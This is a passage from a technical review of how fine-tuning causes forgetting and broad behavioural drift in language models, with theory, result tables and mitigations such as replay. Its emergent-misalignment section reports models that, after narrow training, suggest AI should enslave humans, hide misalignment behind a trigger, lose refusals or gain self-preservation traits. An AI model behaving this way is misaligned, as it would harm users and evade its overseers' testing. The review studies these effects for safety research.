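The bounds for a cycle apply only after more than T repetitions, and they are far apart. With ten tasks, T²/√k falls below 1, the maximum possible forgetting, only after 10,000 rounds of training. The bound for random order depends on d, so it is useless for a model with billions of parameters unless the tasks determine nearly all of them.

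Later work removed the dependence on d. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence even if no task repeats. For tasks drawn with repeats, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proves that the average loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t^(3/4), where t is the number of rounds. Earlier proofs had reached t^(1/4) and then t^(1/2). At 10,000 rounds, the three bounds, from oldest to newest, are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 times their constants. All these guarantees assume that one function fits every task; if the labels conflict, some loss must remain in any order.

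### Similar inputs and similar rules

Researchers can set the similarity between two tasks exactly by using a "teacher" network to generate the right answers for each task. Lee, Goldt and Saxe did this with two-layer networks that had a separate output layer for each task, and found the most forgetting when the two teachers were moderately similar, according to Evron and colleagues. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* also finds that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity in linear models with far more parameters than they need.

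The word "similarity" covers both inputs and rules, and Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate the two. For wide networks with one output layer shared by all tasks, a simplified version of their theory gives

forgetting of task 1 after task 2 = 2(γRF − γrule)

γRF measures how much the tasks' rules depend on input features that both tasks share, and γrule measures how closely the rules agree on those features. Forgetting is the squared error on the first task's training data, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero scores 1.

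With one input per task and labels of 1 or −1, the formula reduces to cos²φ(1 − cos φ)² if the labels are the same and cos²φ(1 + cos φ)² if they are opposite. At an angle of 10°, forgetting is 0.0002 with the same label and 3.8 with opposite labels. Both cases use the same pair of inputs, so any measure of input overlap would have the same value for both.

Shan and colleagues tested this on tasks built from photographs, varying how many images two tasks shared, how many of those mattered to the rule, and how many had reversed labels. Forgetting followed the formula and didn't depend on how much the images overlapped overall. On standard sequences of tasks, networks with more layers forgot less after one new task because depth reduced the conflict between tasks.

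The study also covers networks with a separate output layer for each task and a strong penalty on changing the shared layer. Their behaviour depends on the load, the number of examples per task divided by the width of the network. Below a load of 1, the network can fit the new task through its new output layer alone, and it forgets nothing. Between 1 and a critical load of 1/γsim², where γsim is a combined measure of similarity from −1 to 1, the network still forgets nothing and fits every new training example, but it fails completely on new inputs from the new task. Above the critical load, it learns the new task and partly forgets the old one.

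For example, with γsim = 0.5 and 1,000 hidden units, this failure occurs when the number of training examples is between 1,000 and 4,000. A developer who measured only forgetting would think training had gone perfectly. If γsim is negative, the failure persists no matter how many examples are added. The exact theory covers two tasks and a single hidden layer that starts from random weights, so these thresholds don't carry over to a pre-trained language model.

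### When fine-tuning changes the features

In the lazy regime, the features a model extracts from its inputs stay nearly fixed. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses what happens when these features change. A developer adapting an image classifier to new categories usually adds a new output layer with random weights. The developer can then train the whole network or, in linear probing, only the new layer.

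Their theory uses a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which the matrix B computes the features and v is the output layer. Each row of the training loss's gradient with respect to B is a linear combination of the training inputs. If an input z is perpendicular to all of them, its features, Bz, never change. The features of the training inputs do change, and the output layer adapts to the changed features.

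Suppose the removal firm opens in a new city. To predict a job's price, its model adds the number of boxes and flights of stairs to get a difficulty score, then multiplies that score by a local rate. The correct rate is 1, but the model's rate starts at 0. The firm trains the model on job A, which has one box, no stairs and a price of 1.

| | Rate | Weight on boxes | Weight on stairs | Price of job A | Price of job C |
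|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training only the rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training everything | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Job C, with one flight and no boxes, should also cost 1. Training all the parameters reaches the right price for job A partly by raising the weight on boxes, so the rate ends up too low to price job C's flight of stairs correctly. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the square of the rate minus the square of the box weight constant, which determines where training ends.

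Training everything still brought job C closer to the right price than before. Kumar and colleagues define feature distortion as performing worse than linear probing, so a model with distorted features isn't necessarily worse than the base model.

Their theorem says that if the pre-trained features are good and the output layer starts far from the right one, the loss on a broad enough evaluation distribution stays above a positive limit throughout training:

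√L ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(h, h²/‖θ*‖) / (1 + ‖θ*‖)² − ε ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | the expected squared loss on the evaluation distribution, at any point in training |
| σ | the mean square of the evaluation inputs in the direction where it is smallest |
| c | the cosine of the largest principal angle between the directions the features use and those missing from the training data |
| k | the number of features |
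| h | the error of the initial output layer v0, with h² = \|(v0·v*)² − (v*·v*)²\|, where v* is the right output layer |
| θ* | the true function |
| ε | a limit on how far the pre-trained features are from ideal ones |

The features don't change in the missing directions, so the model can be accurate there only if its output layer comes close to v*. But the output layer can't move that far unless the features of the training inputs change a lot too, which causes errors on those inputs instead. The bound disappears if ε is too large or if the output layer starts out right, and the second condition suggests training the output layer first and then the whole network.

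Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods on image classifiers. The results are averages over six training distributions and ten shifted distributions, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on shifted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

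Three of the ten shifts account for most of the gap between 59.3% and 66.2%. Training the whole network beat linear probing on the two test sets built to resemble the training data most closely. Stopping early didn't close the gap, even when the researchers chose the stopping point using the shifted data (61.3% against 67.1%).

Measurements of the features support the theory only in part. On one animal dataset, training the whole network moved the features of familiar kinds of images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as the theory predicts, but still almost as much as the others. Training the output layer first reduced both movements to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that a poor initial output layer caused them.

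Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best part of a network to train depends on what has changed in the data. Early layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, and the last layer for changed labels. On all seven datasets in their main comparison, training a single block beat training the whole network. In one experiment, a model adapted to a stream of unlabeled, corrupted images. Its accuracy was 46.5% with no adaptation, 49.0% when only the first block adapted, and 1.8% when all the layers did. When the researchers reset the model after every image, adapting all the layers gave 47.8%, so the collapse came from accumulated updates.

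*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) examines when changing features is useful. In a simplified network, the scale of the weights before pre-training determines whether fine-tuning reuses old features, learns new ones, or does both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network do both, which helps when the new task needs only some of the pre-trained features. The paper measures error on the new task, so its theory doesn't predict error on the old one. A developer who downloads a pre-trained model can't choose those initial weights.

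Supervised fine-tuning of a language model normally keeps the existing output layer, which already gives sensible probabilities. Kumar and colleagues' mechanism should therefore be weaker in this setting than in a classifier with a new, randomly initialized output layer, although features can still change for other reasons.

### How curvature can redirect an update

A random direction in a model with 1.7 billion parameters has, on average, less than a millionth of its squared length in any given 1,000-dimensional subspace. One might therefore expect training on maths problems to miss the few directions that control a model's refusals. But the gradient can turn towards those directions, as in Springer and colleagues' analysis of drift. For small steps adding up to a short training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps),

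θ(t) − θ0 = −t·g + ½t²·Hg + (terms of order t³)

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian. Even if g has no component in a sensitive direction, Hg may have one.

The removal firm's earlier run on jobs A and B is an example. Its initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only the box charge, which doesn't affect job C because its price depends only on stairs. But H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Hg is (−2, −1) and the stair charge begins to fall, by about ½t². If job C's original price was right, its squared error is about ¼t⁴ at first. The error later grows more slowly, and it stops growing when the stair charge reaches 0. This model is linear, so an update can change direction during training even in the lazy regime. In a neural network, changes in the Jacobians can change the direction further.

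Springer and colleagues measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how strongly small parameter changes affect the model's answer probabilities on safety prompts. They assume that the base model's answers to these prompts are already ideal, so the added loss is KL(base‖fine-tuned), which is about ½ΔᵀFΔ for a small parameter change Δ. They claim that this loss grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training if F is large in only a few directions, g is nearly perpendicular to those directions, and Hg is not.

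Their theorems don't quite establish this. The approximation to the loss has an error on the order of the distance moved cubed. Early in training that distance is proportional to t, so the error is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The claim needs a further argument that these cubic terms cancel. It also needs g to be almost exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, because otherwise ordinary first-order movement dominates at the start.

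For each weight matrix in a fine-tuned model, the Overlap Score from their experiments is

OS = (R·vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R·vec(ΔW))

ΔW is the change in the matrix, vec puts its entries in a single column, and R is a random projection that compresses them to 4,096 numbers. F is estimated in the compressed space from 100 safe answers. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, the score is the estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ applied to one matrix at a time.

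The table gives the harmfulness ratings from those experiments, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
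| 100 instructions selected by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama models trained with LoRA on summaries or maths were no more harmful than the base model. The same 100 maths problems made Qwen much more harmful and barely affected Llama. The Overlap Score didn't reflect this. When the researchers trained all the weights, the maths problems had a low score but made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected instructions did.

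A high score also doesn't show that curvature caused the damage. Openly harmful answers contradict the model's safe ones, so their gradient may point in sensitive directions from the first step. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how much the initial gradient overlaps with those directions, then track the score and harmfulness over several checkpoints. Springer and colleagues report results only for finished runs, so the predicted growth with t⁴ remains untested.

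## Changes in behaviour on unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which matters only when someone asks for something dangerous. It can also change what the model tells ordinary users about subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws (*Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, 2026). According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested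 that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they also found it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

Models did not become misaligned when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The second result shows that flawed code in the answers isn't enough to cause misalignment. In another experiment, which Hunter and colleagues summarise, a model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who tested it without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

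The figure of 20% depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues' main test has only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets each and asked them the same questions. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00. But on a larger test, the same training raised discrimination by 0.18 of the largest possible increase. Training on misaligned maths answers also produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but it raised deception by 0.31 on the same scale as discrimination.

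Two precautions make the larger test more convincing. It excluded questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice wasn't tested on medical questions. For 12 of the 13 datasets, it also included a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change, rather than the prompts or the act of fine-tuning.

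Models differed widely in how much they changed. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the increase was 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, 0.306 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The Ministral model also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparently malicious behaviour may be due to reduced ability. The Qwen model may have changed so little because LoRA altered the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had a single training run, so the published error ranges don't include variation between runs.

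### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century even in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

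That dataset has an unusual pattern. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, instead used 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, which they had checked for anything related to safety. They translated the set from English into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models three times on each version. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 dangerous requests. The table gives some of the results for requests in English.

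| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on almost the same content made one model much more compliant and the Qwen model less compliant. The Qwen model's improvement is doubtful because it also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, which suggests it was simply getting worse.

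The results also depended on the language of the test. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the English data complied with English requests about as often as before. When trained on the Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original model. But fine-tuning in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer English requests. A company that adapted this model for Brazil and ran the standard English safety test would probably conclude that the model had become safer.

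Changes in general knowledge didn't reliably accompany these changes in compliance, and the size of the internal change didn't reliably predict them either. Hawkins and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed the difference between each model's internal states for dangerous and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, English data changed this difference most but often changed compliance least. In the two Llama models, the smallest internal changes accompanied the largest rises in compliance, while in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small internal changes accompanied more refusals.

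The training settings were aggressive; with a milder LoRA setting, the small Gemma model's compliance after the Hindi data rose to 44.8% instead of 76.8%. The aggressive settings may partly explain why harmless data had such large effects here and almost none in Domingues and colleagues' controls, which also used larger models. The Irish results are hard to interpret because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

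The mix of answers in a dataset can also affect a model's answers on another task. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to classify customer reviews from an online shop, then tested it on film reviews. Its accuracy on the film reviews rose from 51.45% to 77.15%. When they raised the share of negative reviews in the training set from about 20% to 50%, accuracy on film reviews reached only 57.80%, and the model called more of them negative. They suggest that it had learned to treat long reviews as negative, because the negative reviews in the shop's data were longer. A habit like this could shift a behaviour score and be mistaken for a change of character.

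### Twenty-four traits measured against each other

Each of these experiments measured a few effects of one kind of training. Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in turn, including spitefulness, power-seeking, cooperation and concern for animals. After each attempt, they scored the model on all 24 traits, measuring shifts in standard deviations within the experiment, as described earlier.

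The researchers used four methods to strengthen a trait: a system prompt telling the model to show it, eight example answers in the prompt demonstrating it, SFT on 50 such answers, and GRPO with a reward for showing it. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pre-trained version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 runs. The researchers excluded 24 of these because the intended trait barely changed. They also used SFT to push seven traits in the opposite direction, and 21 of those runs succeeded.

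Across the 237 successful runs, the average shift in the other traits was typically 0.27 times the shift in the intended trait. For example, a run that raised the intended trait by 2 standard deviations would move the others by about 0.5 standard deviations on average, some up and some down. Stronger pushes tended to cause more spillover. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, model type and direction of push.

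Some of the pairs are worrying. SFT on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests (by 0.84 on average) and more punitive (by 0.62). A developer who wanted a more cooperative assistant would have little reason to test for either side effect. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation score by 1.10.

#### What predicts the shifts

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting the effects of SFT. The table gives the rank correlation, ρ, between each forecast and the measured shifts. A ρ of 1 would mean that the forecast ranked all the shifts in the right order.

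| Basis of the forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of SFT on other traits, on the same model | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| SFT on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
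| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (trait B on trait A, to forecast A on B) | 0.18 |

The top result is less impressive than it looks because all three models learned from the same 50 answers for each trait, and natural answers never show one trait alone. If the answers meant to demonstrate cooperation also sounded stern, every model trained on them would become sterner. Two of the three models also share their pre-training. The figure therefore measures how well a pilot run on another model forecasts the effect of a particular dataset, which is useful, but it doesn't show that cooperation itself leads to punitiveness.

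System prompts are an alternative that needs no training. Example answers in the prompt were much less reliable. They predicted SFT shifts at 0.67 in the pre-trained Qwen model but only 0.16 in the finished one.

The average effect of training on other traits predicted SFT shifts as accurately as system prompts did, even though it used no information about the trait being trained. Much of the spillover must therefore be general drift that occurs whatever the developer is trying to teach. To measure this drift more directly, the researchers trained each model on three neutral datasets, built the same way but aimed at no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, these datasets shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The model's responses showed less care for the user (down 0.34) and slightly more willingness to help with harmful requests (up 0.15).

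The model's average drift over the trait runs was mostly back towards its pre-trained version. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pre-trained and the finished model. This may mean that almost any fine-tuning removes some of the character that developers trained into the model. However, the correlation was only 0.43 with the neutral data alone, so the evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the first figure suggests.

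The direction of drift can also depend on the source of the training answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on neutral answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). For a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

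The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. A single model judged all the responses in the main experiment, and the researchers only spot-checked its agreement with people. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, also overlap in meaning, so a shift in both may be one change counted twice.

### Four explanations

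Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, and four accounts are worth comparing.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that code and conversation share *tangent directions*. If a model's answer to "How can I make money quickly?" is sensitive to the parameter changes that training on insecure code causes, that training will change the answer too. The tangent kernel should then predict how much the answer changes, but not whether the new answer will be malicious, polite or just different.

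In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue for a related explanation based on *overlapping features*. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some property of the text, such as being about medicine or being cruel. If a model has more features than its activations have dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the directions for "insecure code" and "wants to harm the user" have a cosine of 0.3. Strengthening the insecure-code feature by 1 then adds 0.3 along the harmful direction. If they are right, the training examples closest to harmful features should do the most damage, whatever their subject.

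The *Piggyback Hypothesis*, also from 2026, suggests that the cause is the chat template, the special markers a chat system puts around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The markers are the same in a coding task and a conversation about boredom. Training might link the new behaviour to the markers, so that it would then appear in every chat. This would resemble the trigger experiment, except that the trigger would always be present. If this is right, changing the markers at test time should remove much of the misbehaviour, and limiting what the model learns at the markers during training should prevent it.

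The fourth account is *persona selection*. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training narrows these down to a range of assistants. New training data changes which character is most plausible. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a malicious character, and each insecure answer is three times as likely to come from such a character as from a helpful one. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so they become about 59 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. A real model needn't follow this arithmetic, but it shows how narrow evidence could have broad effects. The account also fits the security-class control, because a helpful teacher would write the same flawed code on request, so the examples leave the odds unchanged. It fits the bird names too,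 since a writer who uses them is probably from the 19th century.

The persona account predicts broad, coherent changes that look like a shift in a person's character. It also predicts that different ways of evoking the same character should have similar side effects.

These accounts can overlap. Two prompts may have similar Jacobians because they share features, and a persona might itself be a feature. The security-class control doesn't rule out the tangent account, because the base model already gives flawed code a higher probability when the user has asked for it. The residuals are then smaller, so fine-tuning moves the parameters less.

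### Experiments that separate them

The sharpest tests so far come from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They wanted to know whether misalignment spreads evenly or is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data. For each test prompt x, they took the base model's internal activations, h(x), and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine( h(x), average of h over the training prompts )

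They did this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations, that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil each answer was. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't already getting much worse answers than the others.

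That correlation makes the relationship look stronger than it is, for two reasons. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the variation between single prompts, and they report the network layer where the relationship was strongest. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data. These prompts leave more room for a bad answer, which may explain part of the pattern. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem, and the pattern held there too.

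The tangent and feature accounts predict a gradual decline with distance. Such a decline is evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, which should affect distant prompts as much as near ones. Li and colleagues tested for such a switch by giving four models either a system prompt to act evil or eight examples of evil answers, and comparing them with models fine-tuned on insecure code.

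| Method | Average ρ between distance and evil score | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| System prompt to act evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

The averages suggest a clear difference, but the individual results are less consistent. In the Olmo model, the evil system prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, close to that from fine-tuning. The test is also evidence mainly against a crude version of the persona account. In a more refined version, a model might adopt a malicious character more readily in situations like those where it learned about the character, so misbehaviour would also decline with distance.

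Li and colleagues next tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. An earlier study had found that models trained on different harmful datasets changed in very similar directions, as one would expect if they all adopted the same persona. In the Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04.

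The researchers then removed each direction from the activations of the model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. A single evil direction shared by all these models can't explain that result. The form of the data also seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers rewrote advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, and kept the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

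However, there is some evidence that misaligned models share internal components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the most important attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens) in several misaligned models. Three of the five highest-ranked locations appear in every model. The same head could still have different functions in different models, and the paper treats shared location and shared function as separate questions.

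Hunter and colleagues' comparison of methods also bears on the persona account. If the side effects come from adopting a character, it shouldn't matter much whether a prompt, SFT or a reward evoked it. System prompts did predict SFT shifts fairly well, which is hard to explain by parameter changes alone, since a prompt doesn't change any parameters. But the shifts from SFT and GRPO, which both change parameters, correlated at only 0.42. The researchers conclude that the persona account is right about the general direction but far from complete. The groups of traits that moved together partly resembled those seen in humans, but cooperation training made models less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would predict.

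None of these comparisons isolates the chat template, because they change the message, the data or the training method. A test of the Piggyback Hypothesis has to change the markers and keep all of those the same. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely alters its meaning, could change the average evil score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes. A drop in misbehaviour after a change to the template might therefore be an effect of changing any part of the prompt, so the test would need a control with equally large changes elsewhere in the prompt.

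The tangent account has had the least direct testing. Awasthi and colleagues have not tested it on a large language model. The nearest evidence is in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), who studied activations instead of Jacobians. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and recorded how the activations for each prompt changed.

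The changes on test prompts were similar to those on training prompts. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the change on each test prompt from the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstruction had a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real change. It was more accurate for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Halfway through the network, this initial overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in reconstruction accuracy, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the initial overlap accounted for 26%.

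This supports the idea that training moves related prompts together, but it can't distinguish the tangent account from the feature account, because both predict it. Similar activations don't guarantee similar Jacobians, and a shared change in activations isn't necessarily harmful. In the same study, fine-tuning on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from an online forum also caused broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most unpopular answers. That is hard to explain as malice learned from malicious data. It looks more like the general drift that Hunter and colleagues found, or the loss of earlier safety training.

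A direct test would use the tangent kernel to predict how much more likely fine-tuning will make a particular harmful answer on each of several hundred unrelated prompts. If the predictions ranked the prompts better than Li and colleagues' distance does, tangent directions would explain something that similarity of activations doesn't.

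## Training methods that reduce degradation

If a pilot run shows a harmful side effect, the developer can stop training sooner, add other data, penalise changes to the model, or restrict the changes that training can make. Stopping sooner takes the least effort, so it is sensible to try it first.

### Stopping early

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the fine-tuning task. In a check on medical data, stopping early kept the model from becoming untruthful more broadly in 67% of cases, so early stopping is worth trying but can't be relied on.

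In 2024, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model for 260 steps on either instructions or recent news articles, using LoRA with six ranks from 8 to 256. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on Wikipedia text with a score that treats the base model's predictions as the right answers. The score rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell, by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in loss on the instruction data and 0.11 on the news. For each dataset, the results for all six ranks lay close to the same line, so neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters reduced forgetting for a given amount of learning.

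Even the smallest adapter weakened the model's refusals. Out of 50 harmful instructions, the base model refused 32, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on instructions refused 16. But Kalajdzievski didn't add any old data to the fine-tuning set, and later work shows that adding it can make a large difference.

### Replay

Replay mixes earlier or general text into the fine-tuning set, so that training also lowers the loss on that text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports 1,500 runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They covered 12 kinds of text, between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each, and replay shares from 0 to 5%. One formula fits the results:

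rise in pre-training loss = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pre-training text in the mixture. The five constants have separate fitted values for each kind of text. For scientific papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, E is 0.06, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Using ten times as much fine-tuning text therefore doubles the first term, and doubling the model's size divides it by 1.7. With 1% replay, 1 + B·p is 6.44, so the model forgets only as much as a model 6.44 times its size would without replay.

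The next table applies the formula to 30 million fine-tuning tokens. The values are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Fine-tuning text | 41 million parameters, no replay | 41 million, 1% replay | 1.27 billion, no replay | 1.27 billion, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

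Replay helps most when the model is small and the new text is unlike the pre-training text. More fine-tuning data increased forgetting because the researchers always chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target text. With more data, the model took longer to overfit, so it reached that checkpoint later and had changed more by then.

Replay doesn't remove E. The researchers attribute E to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pre-training and undid some of the benefit of lowering it. Because of E, the formula gives a rise of about 0.06 even for almost no fine-tuning data, so it is unsuitable for a set of a few dozen examples.

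The average error of the fit is 0.49% of the whole loss, not of the rise. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, which is tiny compared with the 1.82 in the table but larger than the difference between 0.07 and 0.06. The formula also extrapolates fairly well. Constants fitted on models of up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens predicted the pre-training loss of larger models, trained on more data, with an average error of 0.83%.

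Making replayed data 1% of the training mix barely changed the best loss on the target text, although the model took more steps to reach it. When fine-tuning data was scarce, replay sometimes improved the target loss because it reduced overfitting. If the share of replayed data is too large, the model has too little new text to learn from.

Replay can fail by repeating the same few passages. A small store can be enough, since in one run with 1% replay the model saw only about 600,000 replay tokens before its best checkpoint. But when the store was limited and the run was long, the model overfitted to the replay text and forgot more of what that text didn't cover.

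### Replay without the original data

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pre-training data. Marek and colleagues found in 2026 that text generated by the base model can replace it. They first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model completely lost the ability to do earlier tasks. When they mixed in examples that the model had generated before starting each new task, its performance on the earlier tasks didn't drop.

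The researchers then pre-trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With a KL penalty, self-generated text and real pre-training text protected the model about equally well. The penalty trains the model to match the base model's probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary replay, which trains the model to predict the one token that comes next, was only slightly less effective.

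The two methods have the same average gradient on text sampled from the base model, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the full set of probabilities. They can have very different effects on other text, as Marek and colleagues showed by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware.

The chat model generated its own replay text from a prompt containing only the marker that opens a document. The text included the title of a clinical trial, an account of the Cinderella story and some Python code. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether it used this text or pre-training data from another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn another unfamiliar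 distribution.

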